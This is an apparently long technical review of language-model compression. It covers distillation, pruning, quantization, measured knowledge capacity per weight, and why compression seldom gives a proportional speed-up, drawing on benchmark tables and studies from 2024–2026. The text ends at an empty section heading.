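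Distillation reduces the compute needed per token but can make answers longer. On a set of 2024 competition problems, R1 wrote an average of 8,793 reasoning tokens per problem, about twelve times as many as GPT-4o. A student that imitates such solutions will also write long answers, which offsets part of the reduction in compute.

Small models from 2026 are stronger, but it is harder to tell how much of their ability came from a teacher. Mistral documents distillation throughout its Ministral 3 family, whose smallest model improved on mathematics problems but lost factual knowledge. *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall* (2026) describes a similar pattern in its title. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) lists Nvidia's Nemotron-Cascade 2 among the models that used on-policy distillation, which Nvidia applied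 across several subjects and combined with reinforcement learning. Because both families also received other training, their scores can't isolate the effect of distillation as cleanly as DeepSeek's experiment did.

### Minitron: prune first, then distil

A student doesn't have to start from random weights or from someone else's model. In Nvidia's Minitron method, which Muralidharan, Sreenivas and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation*, introduced, it starts as a pruned copy of the teacher:

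1. Run 1,024 samples of text through the teacher and score each layer, neuron, attention head and position in the token lists by how much it contributes.
2. List the possible shapes for a model of the desired size, and cut the tables of weights down to each shape.
3. Train each candidate briefly, on about 1.8 billion tokens, and keep the best one.
4. Train that one for longer to match the original model's probabilities.
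5. To get a still smaller model, repeat the process with the new model.

The weights that survive pruning give the student a big head start. After 1.8 billion tokens of training, pruned models of about 8 billion parameters had a loss between 2.05 and 2.16, compared with 3.95 for a model of that size that started from random weights. Muralidharan and colleagues pruned a 15-billion-parameter model to 8 and 4 billion, and each smaller model needed up to 40 times fewer training tokens than it would have from scratch. Compute for the whole family, however, fell by a factor of only 1.8. A saving of about that size is expected, because the largest model still has to be trained from scratch and has 15 billion of the family's 27 billion parameters.

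*LLM Pruning and Distillation in Practice* (Sreenivas, Muralidharan et al., 2024) applied the method to Llama 3.1 8B. One version dropped 16 of the model's 32 layers, and the other kept all 32 but made them narrower. Both had 4.5 billion parameters. Nvidia had no access to Meta's training data, so it first adapted the teacher, the original 8B model, to its own data with about 100 billion tokens, then distilled on 94 billion. By the usual rules for estimating compute, the whole procedure took about 9 × 10²¹ FLOP, a little over 1% of what training the 8B model had taken. Adapting the teacher accounted for more than half of the procedure's compute.

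| Test | Llama 3.1 8B | Half the layers | Narrower layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, base model | 65.3 | 58.7 | 60.5 |
| GSM8K, base model | 48.6 | 16.8 | 41.2 |
| GSM8K, after instruction tuning | 83.8 | 71.1 | 79.8 |
| HumanEval, after instruction tuning | 72.6 | 42.7 | 47.0 |

The version with half the layers lost more ability than the narrower one, but it runs 2.7 times as fast as the original, while the narrower one runs 1.8 times as fast.

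Nvidia published a checkpoint of the half-depth model from before instruction tuning, after about 94 billion tokens of distillation. In 2026, Shrestha and colleagues fine-tuned it in the same way as their own pruned models. It then scored 23.9% on GSM8K, which is 49% of the original's accuracy, and kept 34% of the original's accuracy on the short programs of MBPP+. It also remained poor at single-digit sums. The base Llama model got 58% of these right before pruning and 13% after, and neither the distillation nor the fine-tuning restored the ability.

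Shrestha and colleagues treat the result as only suggestive, because the model differs from their own in several ways at once. The result is also not an upper limit, since Nvidia's instruction tuning, which included mathematics and code, brought the same half-depth design to 85% of the original's GSM8K score, though HumanEval stayed at 59%. The tuning may have brought out abilities the distilled model still had, or it may have taught the model school mathematics afresh, and the scores fit both explanations.

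Distillation methods that use less compute lose more of the teacher's ability. *Reasoning-preserved Efficient Distillation of Large Language Models via Activation-aware Initialization* (He, Tang and colleagues, 2026) examines methods that freeze the teacher's weights and train only small inserted parts. With one such method, Llama 3.1 8B scored 63% on GSM8K after losing 4 of its 32 layers, 49% after losing 6 and 14% after losing 8. Another method shortens the lists of numbers passed between layers, and a 1.7-billion-parameter student made this way from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen scored 9%.

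He and colleagues trace the second failure to the new tables of weights, which started as small random numbers. During training, the largest directions in these tables grew fastest, until a few dominated and the model could barely distinguish one token from another. When the tables were instead initialized to select the teacher's most important channels, the student recovered much of the reasoning ability. The method therefore caused some of the loss, and a student of that size could do better.

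### Is a good student evidence of unused weights?

DeepSeek trained its students on samples chosen mainly to teach reasoning, and tested them mostly on mathematics, science and code. A student with a twentieth of R1's parameters got 91% of its score, but R1 may use the rest of its weights for things those tests don't cover.

The students also had plenty of knowledge before they were trained on R1's output. Qwen 2.5 was trained on 18 trillion tokens, based on the figure *Minitron-SSM* (2025) gives for the 3-billion-parameter version. The 800,000 samples taught these models to reason at length with the knowledge they already had. A fairer test of R1's spare capacity would train a small model from scratch on everything R1 learned, then compare the two across the full range of tasks.

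Better training is another reason it's hard to tell how much a student learned from its teacher. Sreenivas and colleagues also cut a 12-billion-parameter Mistral model to 8 billion parameters, and the student scored 36.2 on HumanEval, compared with the teacher's 23.8. Compression alone can't explain this improvement. The student was trained on another 380 billion tokens of Nvidia's data, which probably contained more useful code than the teacher had seen.

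Distillation can also improve a network without changing its size. Hinton and colleagues trained ten copies of a speech-recognition network and averaged their predictions, which raised accuracy from 58.9% to 61.1%. They then distilled the ten into one network of the original size, which reached 60.8%. The original network therefore already had enough weights for that accuracy, which suggests that ordinary training had left some of its capacity unused. *Trajectory-Refined Distillation* describes a recent version for language models in which the same model is both teacher and student, with different context in each role.

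Small models also improve from one generation to the next, for many reasons at once. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) says that its smallest model, with 2.3 billion effective parameters (5 billion stored), roughly matches Gemma 3 27B. It scores 37.5 on AIME 2026 against the older model's 20.8, and 60.0 on MMLU-Pro against 67.6. But Gemma 4 can reason at length before it answers, which Gemma 3 could not do. Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling-Small* (2026) describes a 276-billion-parameter model that performs about as well as the company's earlier one with 975 billion. Such pairs show that the older model was larger than it needed to be for those tests, given what developers know now, but not that anyone could remove its extra parameters without lowering its scores.

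## How much unused capacity do current language models have?

Compression results depend on the method, and a better method might remove more. Researchers can instead measure how much information the weights hold and compare it with the space they take up. Two groups did this by training models on data whose information content they could calculate exactly.

### Two bits of knowledge per weight

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented up to 10 million people and gave each a random gender, birth date, birth city, university, major and employer. These details have about 2.1 × 10¹⁴ possible combinations, so specifying one person's takes log₂(2.1 × 10¹⁴), or 47.6 bits. For a million people with names drawn from a pool of 160 million, each name adds 7.3 bits, for a total of about 55 million bits.

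They turned these details into short biographies with varied wording and trained models of 1 million to 500 million weights on nothing else, until each model had met every fact 1,000 times. They then calculated the number of bits stored per weight:

R = [N log₂(N₀/e^(p₁)) + N log₂(S₀/e^(p₂))] / P,

where N is the number of people, N₀ the number of possible names, S₀ the number of possible combinations of details and P the number of weights. The model's average loss is p₁ on a name and p₂ on one person's details. A model that knows everyone's details perfectly has p₂ = 0 and gets credit for all 47.6 bits per person. One that guesses evenly among the combinations has p₂ = ln S₀ and gets none.

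The best models stored at least 2 bits per parameter, and none stored more than 2.3. The result was much the same for deep and shallow networks, for Llama's design, and even for networks without feed-forward blocks. After fine-tuning, the models could also answer questions about these people, so they had learned more than the wording. At 2 bits per parameter, a 7-billion-parameter model can hold 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimate is more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and all English textbooks.

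### 3.6 bits of random data per weight

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, used random sequences of tokens, which contain no patterns to learn. Each sequence had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it carried 64 × 11 = 704 bits. A model that has memorised part of a sequence can encode it in fewer bits, and the number of bits saved is the amount it has memorised. For example, a model that gives every correct token a probability of one half needs only 64 bits to encode the sequence, so it has memorised the other 640.

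The researchers trained models with up to 20 million weights on larger and larger data sets. The total amount each model memorised rose at first and then levelled off. A model with 6.86 million weights stopped at about 25 million bits, the equivalent of 36,000 complete sequences. The researchers estimated the capacity of such models at about 3.6 bits per weight.

This is higher than Allen-Zhu and Li's figure, but Morris and colleagues counted any reduction in the length of the code, while Allen-Zhu and Li counted facts that a model could connect to a name.

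### What this means for a 16-bit weight

Two bits of facts per weight is 12.5% of a 16-bit weight, and 3.6 bits of memorised data is 22.5%. Llama 3 8B takes up 16 GB at 16 bits per weight, but on these figures it can hold only 2 GB of facts or 3.6 GB of memorised data. It therefore seems possible to compress it four to eight times.

Some of the storage used for weights is certainly surplus. When Morris and colleagues doubled it from 16 to 32 bits per weight during training, capacity rose only 9%, from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight. Allen-Zhu and Li found that rounding the weights of trained models to 8 bits did no noticeable harm, even to models already at capacity.

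Rounding the weights to 4 bits, however, reduced the models' capacity from 2 bits of knowledge per weight to 0.7. A 4-bit weight should have room for 2 bits of knowledge, but GPTQ, the rounding method used, can't separate the digits that carry knowledge from those that don't. The network also has to run on its weights as they are. A shorter description of the same knowledge may exist without anyone knowing how to find it or run a model from it efficiently.

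The measurements also leave out a lot of what ordinary models learn. A model can memorize random tokens or random biographies without learning to do arithmetic or write code, so a model that has those skills might make some use of the other 12 to 14 bits. Both groups also used small networks, the largest with half a billion weights.

Large models usually do much better at 4 bits than the fall to 0.7 would suggest. Possible reasons are that common benchmarks test well-known facts and that those models had unused capacity before quantization. Quantization-aware training may also help. But a 4-bit weight can't store more than 4 bits of information, so models released in that format have lost most of this apparent unused capacity.

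### How training fills the space

A model reaches its capacity only with enough training. Allen-Zhu and Li found that models stored 1 bit per weight instead of 2 when each fact appeared 100 times in training instead of 1,000. Other text also takes up capacity. When seven eighths of the training tokens were useless and each useful fact appeared 100 times, models stored a twentieth as much useful knowledge as they did without the useless tokens. Marking the useful text with a special token, much as a web address marks a page from Wikipedia, reduced the drop from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2.

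The next table shows the capacity of three models, calculated at 3.6 bits per weight. The last column shows each model's capacity per training token.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Capacity | Capacity per training token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 79 GB | 2.1 bits |
| Llama 3 8B (2024) | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 1,875 | 3.6 GB | 0.002 bits |
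| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) | 1.6 trillion | 33 trillion | 21 | 720 GB | 0.17 bits |

For comparison, LLaMA 13B's perplexity of 5.09 on Wikipedia text means that each token carried about 2.3 bits that the model couldn't predict. GPT-3 therefore had almost enough room to memorise the unpredictable part of its training text. But it was trained on most of that text only once or a few times, so it probably stored far less than it could have. Llama 3 8B has room for less than a thousandth of the unpredictable part of its training text.

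When Morris and colleagues trained models on ordinary web text, the models memorised individual passages until they had no capacity left. When the training text exceeded that capacity, the models memorised less of each passage and predicted new text better, presumably because storing shared patterns takes less capacity than storing each passage separately.

A model can have more to learn than it can store and still have unused capacity. Meta reported that Llama 3 8B was still improving after 15 trillion tokens, so at least some of its weights could still be put to better use. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is much closer to GPT-3 than to Llama 3 8B on a logarithmic scale of tokens per parameter, which suggests that the largest current models may have more unused capacity than small overtrained ones. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's figure is the roughest in the table, because most of its weights are in experts and have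 only 4 bits each. Allen-Zhu and Li found that a mixture-of-experts design with 32 experts reduced capacity by a factor of 1.3.

### Testing real models on rare facts

Bojie Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tested released models instead of specially trained ones. (Allen-Zhu's co-author is a different Li.) Of the test's 1,400 questions, 557 come from the database Wikidata, and many of these ask when a university, museum or bridge was founded. Another 345 name a computer scientist and ask for the person's field and one paper, system, institution or co-author. GPT-5 wrote 401, mostly easy ones, and the remaining 97 are mainly manual additions.

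Li sorted the questions into seven levels of 200 using six models of increasing size, from Qwen 2.5 0.5B to Gemini 3.1 Pro. A question's level depends on the smallest model that answered it correctly, and the seventh level contains questions that all six got wrong. Li later removed 89 ambiguous or faulty questions, which left 1,311.

Across 93 open models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters, the score rose by about 16 percentage points for every tenfold increase in size. Size alone accounted for 91% of the variation in scores. For mixture-of-experts models, the total number of parameters accounted for 67% of the variation, compared with 41% for the number used for each token, which is consistent with idle experts also storing facts.

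Li then checked whether newer models know more than older ones of the same size. By the Densing Law's estimate, a model can match one twice its size released about 3.5 months earlier. If that held for rare facts, scores at a fixed size would rise by 1.29 points a month. Across 100 models released between September 2023 and June 2026, scores rose by 0.13 points a month (95% confidence interval −0.04 to 0.33).

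Li compared this with scores that developers had published for other tests.

| Test | Models | Gain per month at a fixed size | Variation explained by size |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 30 | 1.99 points | 52% |
| MMLU-Pro | 25 | 0.82 points | 69% |
| MMLU | 30 | 0.58 points | 71% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 10 | 0.03 points | 90% |
| Li's questions | 93 | 0.09 points | 91% |

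### How reliable is the flat trend?

The first version of the study attracted attention for a different claim, that it could reveal the size of closed models. *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes* (Sturb and LawrenceC, 2026) found that the code raised negative scores to zero at each level, contrary to the paper's description, and that 131 questions were ambiguous or wrong. Correcting both problems reduced the estimated size of the largest closed models from around 10 trillion parameters to around 1.5 trillion. Li replied that an AI agent had produced the paper, code and data in about four days and that posting the paper had been premature. The revised version estimates that GPT-5.5 has between 1.5 and 15 trillion parameters, a range too wide to be of much use.

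The result about change over time was much more robust. Sturb and LawrenceC repeated the analysis with separate baselines for each developer and each model family, without reasoning variants, and without the open models that Li had used to sort the questions. In every version, the trend stayed within 0.4 points a month of zero.

A tenfold increase in size is worth about 15 points in this analysis, so Li's best estimate of 0.13 points a month is still equivalent to making models 1.3 times as large every year. The upper end of the interval is equivalent to 1.8 times, while the Densing Law implies almost 11 times. The study therefore rules out rapid improvement but is consistent with slow improvement.

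Refusals could also hide some progress, because "I don't know" scores the same as a wrong answer. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 51.1%, compared with 72.6% for the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but at the fifth level it declined 85% of the questions, while the older model declined 15%. These closed models weren't part of the time trend, but if newer open models also decline more questions than older ones, the trend understates how much knowledge they store.

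### Is a small model short of room for facts?

Li's explanation is that skills can be compressed but facts can't. A table of the products of all pairs of numbers below 1,000 would take up to 20 million bits, but a short multiplication procedure can replace it. No such procedure produces a museum's founding year. Even when the range is known to be 1500 to 2025, specifying the year takes about 9 more bits, and having the founding years of a thousand other museums does little to reduce that. Better training can therefore find shorter procedures for skills, but the facts still take as much room as before.

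This fits the smallest Ministral and Gemma 4 models, which beat much larger ones at competition mathematics but not on tests that need more knowledge.

However, when von Rad and colleagues pruned half of Llama 3.1 8B's weights, the model lost far more of its reasoning than of its knowledge. Skills seem compressible in that a developer can train a smaller network to have them. But they are fragile in a network that is already trained, perhaps because every step of a procedure has to work, while damaging one fact leaves the others intact.

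Limited capacity also can't be the whole reason small models miss rare facts. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that a 7-billion-parameter model could hold all the knowledge in English Wikipedia. Yet 546 of Li's Wikidata questions are at levels three to seven, which consist of questions that Qwen 2.5 7B got wrong. Many of the answers are probably on Wikipedia. Each may have appeared too rarely in the training data, or other information may have filled the model's capacity.

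Li's data also suggest that how well a model knows a fact depends mainly on how often the training text states that particular fact. Among researchers with similar numbers of citations, models knew much more about those with a popular tool or a Wikipedia page, and they knew the names of famous bridges far better than their opening years. A developer who rewrote rare facts in many different ways could probably get a small model to learn more of them. The trend might be flat partly because developers have had little reason to try this.

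### Could a model look facts up instead?

A model with a search tool doesn't need to store the founding year of every museum. English Wikipedia has about 4.5 billion words, or around 27 GB of plain text at six bytes a word, and storing that on a disk costs far less than storing it in an AI chip's memory. Li cites earlier work by Mallen and colleagues in which models successfully looked up obscure facts that they couldn't recall.

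Search should work best on questions like Li's, because each one names the thing to search for. In other tasks, the model first has to identify which facts are relevant. A doctor who has never heard of a disease is unlikely to look it up, and a model that hasn't stored a theorem may not search for it during a proof. Searching also adds text for the model to process, which takes computation each time, while a stored fact is available immediately.

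Li's study was meant to measure stored facts and didn't test whether search can replace knowledge in a model's weights. Li takes the low scores on the hardest questions, at most about 28%, as a sign that no model was using search. A useful experiment would give a small model with strong reasoning a good search tool and compare it with a large model on tasks that don't specify which facts are needed. Search can probably replace much of the trivia in a model's weights, but it is less clear whether it can replace the background knowledge a model uses to reason.

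### Do larger networks learn simpler solutions?

One view is that most of a large network is needed only during training. A larger network gives the training algorithm more possible solutions to search, but the solution it finds may use only a small part of the network. The best-known evidence is "The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis", which found that a small part of a trained image classifier could often match the performance of the whole. On this view, the removable share should grow with network size.

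A second argument uses the second derivatives of the loss, which also appear in pruning formulas. For a trained network, mathematicians can choose directions in the space of weights so that each has its own curvature λ. The effective dimension is

N_eff = Σ λᵢ/(λᵢ + z),

where z is a chosen cutoff. A direction with curvature far above z counts as almost 1, and one far below it as almost 0. With z = 1 and curvatures of 100, 10, 0.01 and 0.001, the effective dimension is 1.9, so the network behaves roughly as if it had two parameters instead of four. *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models* (Maddox and colleagues, 2020), which Gwern's *‘NN sparsity’ directory* lists, found that effective dimension can fall as image classifiers get larger.

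The calculation used only the 100 or so largest curvatures, for networks with 100,000 to 1.6 million weights. Each curvature adds at most 1 to the total, so the total could not exceed about 100. Maddox and colleagues say the small curvatures contribute very little, but their combined contribution depends on how many there are. With z = 1, a million directions with a curvature of 0.001 would add 999. A good classifier of 100 kinds of photo probably needs more than 100 adjustable directions.

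A third argument comes from learning theory. If someone can describe a trained model in K bits, and it was trained on n independent examples, then with probability 1 − δ,

error on new examples ≤ error in training + √[(K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n].

If a model compresses to a million bits and trains on 100 million examples, its error rate on new examples can be at most about 6 percentage points higher than on the training examples. For Llama 3 8B's full 128 billion bits and the same number of examples, that limit would be about 2,100 percentage points, which is useless because an error rate can't exceed 100%. A useful bound therefore requires extreme compression. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) obtained useful bounds for language models with up to 849 million parameters, and found that larger models were more compressible and had better bounds.

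The researchers achieved this compression by training only a small number of adjustable values, which determined the changes to all the weights. The resulting models predict text much worse than ordinary ones and write samples that are close to nonsense. They show that a large network can learn something from text in very few bits, but not that anyone could compress a good language model as far.

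The opposing view is that well-trained language models have little unused capacity. A network might learn grammar with 1% of its weights, but training wouldn't leave the rest idle, because the text always contains something else that would lower the loss a little. If the network runs out of general patterns to learn, it can memorise names and dates. Kaplan and colleagues' finding that loss keeps falling as models grow supports this. On this view, reports of highly prunable networks mostly come from networks that were trained too little or tests that were too easy.

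Pruning half the weights from LLaMA models reduced accuracy much less in the 65B model than in the 13B, so the larger model seems to have had more unused capacity. This may be because it was larger or because it had less training for its size. Meta trained the 13B on 1 trillion tokens (77 per parameter) and the 65B on 1.4 trillion (22 per parameter).

A network may still have unused capacity when pruning fails. It might spread a simple solution over all its weights, so that deleting any of them hurts performance even though a much smaller network could do the same job. Researchers have tried to get around this by removing directions of low curvature in the loss instead of single weights, but the right way to divide up the network may be something else.

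The evidence suggests that most weights in small overtrained models are in use, though not always for anything their users need. A company that wants a coding assistant, for example, would lose nothing if its model no longer stored the years in which bridges opened. So far, it is easier to train a new small model without such facts than to find them in a finished one and remove them.

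## What does compression save once lost abilities and hardware limits are counted?

A compressed model can lose abilities and rarely speeds up as much as it shrinks, so the net saving is smaller than the reduction in size.

### The same tests for every method

Von Rad and colleagues gave the compressed models the same set of tests to compare pruning, quantization and distillation fairly. The table shows the percentage of the original score that each version kept, first for Llama 3.1 8B and then for Qwen 2.5 7B. The language column uses only their multiple-choice exam in 14 languages, because their own language score averages that exam with a test of social bias.

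| Compression | Knowledge | Languages | Reasoning | Following instructions | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the weights deleted (Wanda) | 84 / 90 | 73 / 90 | 40 / 79 | 73 / 84 | 101 / 77 |
| Two in every four deleted (Wanda) | 61 / 83 | 56 / 67 | 31 / 51 | 44 / 71 | 96 / 89 |
| 4-bit weights (AWQ) | 100 / 99 | 97 / 98 | 87 / 95 | 100 / 100 | 98 / 93 |
| 4-bit weights (GPTQ) | 100 / 99 | 88 / 98 | 81 / 99 | 89 / 91 | 84 / 87 |
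| 8-bit weights and activations | 97 / 100 | 92 / 97 | 88 / 97 | 96 / 96 | 102 / 96 |
| Shrunk by about half, then distilled | 95 / 92 | 76 / 88 | 61 / 57 | 45 / 91 | 84 / 72 |

Quantization did best in almost every comparison, though the 4-bit Llama models lost 13 to 19% of their reasoning score while keeping all their knowledge. The distilled models kept over 90% of their knowledge but only about 60% of their reasoning. The distilled Llama is Nvidia's narrower Minitron model. Nvidia published the half-depth Minitron without instruction tuning, and if the narrower model also lacks it, its 45% for following instructions is weak evidence about distillation.

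The safety score had almost no correlation with performance across 17 compressed models (−0.04). It combines refusing harmful requests, resisting jailbreaks (prompts written to get around refusals) and answering harmless questions that sound dangerous. The score is rough because the automatic judge agreed with human labels on only 61.5% of sampled jailbreak answers.

Guessing also inflates some of these percentages. GPQA, one of the three reasoning tests, has four options per question, so a model that guesses gets 25%. The intact Llama got only 33%, so guessing alone would retain 75% of its score. Deleting half of Llama's weights left 25% of its score on GSM8K, 25% on MATH-500 and 70% on GPQA, which average to the 40% in the table. On the MMLU exam, its accuracy fell from 61.4% to 40.6%. It kept 43% of the part of its score above the 25% expected from guessing, and the version with two in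 every four weights deleted was barely better than guessing. Llama still lost more of its reasoning than its knowledge, but the difference is smaller than the retained scores of 84% for knowledge and 40% for reasoning suggest.

Wang and Bagci (2026), in *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression*, applied this kind of correction to 13 published rankings of which tasks suffer most. In nine of them, the differences between tasks shrank, vanished or reversed once they subtracted the score expected from guessing or compared answers in the same format. For example, Shrestha and colleagues had found a gap of 27–40 points between rating ready-made answers and writing new ones, which fell to 6–25 points after correction. Pruned models are worse at writing answers than at rating them, but the difference is probably smaller than the uncorrected figures suggest.

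Part of the reasoning loss also comes from the choice of calibration text. When Von Rad and colleagues used mathematics and science problems instead of the usual web text, the Llama model pruned by half with SparseGPT scored 55% on GSM8K, up from 36.9%. The new text included GSM8K training problems, so the gain may not carry over fully to other kinds of reasoning. The same change didn't help quantized models.

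### Where the losses become steep

Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Scaling-Down Laws for LLM Compression*, tried to predict these losses from a few measurements. They measured how much compression raised a model's loss on correct answers to mathematics, programming and reading questions. For mathematics and code, the rise under pruning followed

ΔL = A · ((1 − d)/0.3)^γ,

where d is the density and A is the rise when 30% of the weights are gone. A depends on the model's size, its training tokens and its original loss, while γ stays the same across models for each ability.

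When Cheng and colleagues used magnitude pruning, the crude method that ruined OPT-175B, on small Pythia models, losses climbed steeply once fewer than about 80% of the weights remained. In the earlier results, half the weights could be removed. When they used Wanda instead, the loss of their 1-billion and 1.4-billion-parameter test models changed by at most 0.06, equivalent to a 6% change in perplexity. The 80% threshold therefore applies to magnitude pruning, and other methods can remove more weights.

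Quantization with one scale for each output of a layer did a lot of damage at 3 bits but little from 4 bits upward. Giving smaller groups of weights their own scales reduced the damage at 3 bits but made little difference at 4. These experiments used plain rounding, so they don't rule out that better methods work well at 2 bits.

Cheng and colleagues also compressed twelve public models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. The order in which mathematics, code and question answering suffered varied from model to model, and at the same setting the damage varied by a factor of about 100. Wang and Bagci found a more regular pattern for short answers in eight models, where tasks failed in much the same order whether the researchers added random noise to the weights, pruned them or quantized them. Tasks survived longest when the intact model strongly preferred the right answer. But under the quantization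 method GPTQ, the order hardly carried over between models (correlation 0.095), and long written answers didn't follow it reliably, so developers still have to test the abilities they need.

Quantization also has an advantage when methods are compared at equal storage. On four models not used to fit the rule, no pruned or distilled candidate beat the best quantized one by more than 0.047 in loss on mathematics or code. On question answering, distilled students had a much lower loss, but they answered no more questions exactly right than they had before distillation.

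### What an average score hides

A compressed model can get the same score as the original while answering different questions correctly. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, collected 1,707 comparisons between compressed models and their originals. Accuracy was exactly the same in 145 of them, but in half of those 145, at least 7.2% of the answers changed from right to wrong or the reverse. In the most extreme case, a test of 198 questions, 34 answers became wrong and another 34 became right.

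Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, called these changes "flips". Flips in both directions don't make a model worse on average, and some would follow almost any small change to the weights. They matter to a company that has checked the original model on particular cases and assumes the compressed copy will give the same answers. They also make it hard to rule out small differences between models. Singh calculates that it typically takes about 2,160 questions to show that two models score within two points of each other on MMLU. Singh also audited 16 published claims of equivalence and found that none was based on an acceptable difference stated in advance.

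Compression can remove rare knowledge with little change in perplexity. Sathyanarayanan and Xu (2026), in *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove*, rounded activations to 4 bits. In three models, perplexity rose by 6 to 16%, while accuracy on TriviaQA fell by 10 to 17%. Across the four models they compared, a model was six to eight times as likely to lose a fact that only it knew as one that all four knew.

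*The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression* (Wu, Semenova and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict the evidence that rare answers are lost first. It reports that heavily compressed models kept a larger share of their accuracy on obscure subjects than on popular ones. Wang and Bagci argue that the rarity of the answer matters, not the popularity of the subject. For national capitals, how often the capital's name appeared in training text predicted whether a damaged model still knew it, while the frequency of the country's name did not. Wu and Semenova's study also included questions the intact model had got wrong, so lucky guesses could have made knowledge of obscure subjects look more durable. The evidence that rare answers are lost first is stronger, and it also covers pruning and weight quantization.

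Quantization can make a model refuse fewer harmful requests without changing its quality score. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, tested Llama 3.2 3B after 4-bit GPTQ quantization. The model's score for similarity to reference answers didn't change, but its refusal rate on harmful requests fell by 20.9 percentage points.

Compression can also make a model comply with fewer jailbreak prompts. In *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, Kaya (2026) made a 4-bit copy of the same model by simple rounding. The copy complied with 34.8% of jailbreak prompts, compared with 45.0% for the original, but it also refused more harmless requests written in the same style. Random errors of the same size had almost no effect on average, while reversing the sign of the real rounding errors reversed the change. Another common 4-bit format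 caused no shift. Safety therefore depends on the particular compressed file, so testing the original or another 4-bit copy is not enough.

### Why a smaller model isn't proportionally faster

To produce a token, a chip has to read the weights from memory and do arithmetic with them. It can do both at once, so the slower of the two sets the pace:

time per step ≈ max(bytes read / memory speed, FLOP / arithmetic speed).

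The work is memory-bound when reading the weights takes longer than the arithmetic, and compute-bound when the arithmetic takes longer. Which applies usually depends on the batch size, the number of conversations the chip processes together. The chip reads the weights once per step for the whole batch but does the arithmetic for each conversation.

An 8-billion-parameter model has 16 GB of weights at 16 bits or 4 GB at 4 bits, and it needs 16 billion floating-point operations per token. In this example, it runs on a chip roughly like an H100, which reads 3,200 GB and performs 1,000 trillion floating-point operations per second. The 4-bit weights save memory but not computation here, because the chip converts them back to 16 bits before multiplying.

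| Batch size | Reading 16-bit weights | Reading 4-bit weights | Arithmetic | Speed-up from 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 ms | 1.25 ms | 0.016 ms | 4.0× |
| 64 | 5 ms | 1.25 ms | 1.0 ms | 4.0× |
| 128 | 5 ms | 1.25 ms | 2.0 ms | 2.4× |
| 256 | 5 ms | 1.25 ms | 4.1 ms | 1.2× |
| 512 | 5 ms | 1.25 ms | 8.2 ms | 1.0× |

The 4-bit model is four times as fast as the 16-bit model at batch size 1 but no faster at batch size 512. Batching matters far more than compression in this example. The 16-bit model at batch size 512 uses 0.016 ms of chip time per token, while the 4-bit model at batch size 1 uses 1.25 ms, almost 80 times as much.

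Real gains at small batch sizes are smaller because unpacking the weights and comparing each token with earlier ones also take time. *Twice as Fast, Until It Isn't* (2026) reports speed-ups of 1.35 to 2.12 times at batch size 1, but 1.02 times for Gemma 3 12B at batch size 256. *1-Bit Wonder* (2026) also reports that the advantage of low-bit weights disappeared by batch size 256.

The speed-up from 4-bit weights also depends on the software and the chip. On an Nvidia L4, *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) measured a speed-up of 1.38 times with one program and 3.59 times with another. On Huawei's Ascend 910, *W4A16 Mixed-Precision Matrix Multiplication on Decoupled Architecture* (2026) found a speed-up of at most 1.48 times, because one part of the chip unpacks the weights and has to send them through main memory to the part that multiplies.

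A long prompt has the same effect as a large batch, because the model processes all the prompt's tokens together. This explains why 4-bit weights barely raised tokens per second in von Rad and colleagues' speed test, which used 1,024-token prompts and 16-token answers.

Mixture-of-experts models stay memory-bound at larger batch sizes than dense models do. If each token uses 8 of 64 experts, a batch of 512 tokens sends an average of 64 to each expert. According to the table, 4-bit weights could still make the expert computation four times as fast at that size. Frontier models that use this design may therefore gain more from 4-bit weights than dense models.

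When arithmetic limits speed, the chip must do the arithmetic itself in fewer bits to save time. With 8-bit weights and activations, von Rad and colleagues' Llama processed 1.33 times as many tokens per second. *SteerQuant* (2026), which compresses a robot-control model, reports that the matrix multiplications, not counting the model's other work, ran 2.94 times as fast with 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations, and 5.15 times as fast with both at 4 bits.

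### Zeros that a chip can skip

Scattered zeros don't speed up ordinary GPUs because the chip multiplies whole blocks of numbers at a time and can skip a block only if every entry is zero. If half of all weights are zero, in random positions, the chance that all 16 entries in a 4-by-4 block are zero is 1 in 65,536. Storing only the nonzero weights saves memory, but the file must also record where each one belongs, and the chip has to put them back in place before it multiplies.

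In the 2:4 pattern, exactly two of every four neighbouring weights are zero, so the chip can store the other two with a short code for their positions, pick out the matching inputs and do half the multiplications. In theory, this doubles the speed. *SlideSparse* (2026) found that on an A100, an older Nvidia chip, the speedup for Llama 3.2 1B's matrix multiplications rose from 1.16 times with 64 tokens processed together to 2.00 times with 8,192. The pattern therefore helps most with large batches and long prompts, where 4-bit weights help least.

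2:4 sparsity also does the most damage. Von Rad and colleagues' 2:4 sparse Llama ran 1.7 times as fast as the original but kept only 31% of its reasoning score. Versions of Llama pruned and distilled to half the size ran 1.7 to 1.9 times as fast and kept 47 to 61%. Without a lot of retraining, 2:4 sparsity is a poor way to speed up a language model.

### Do the savings multiply?

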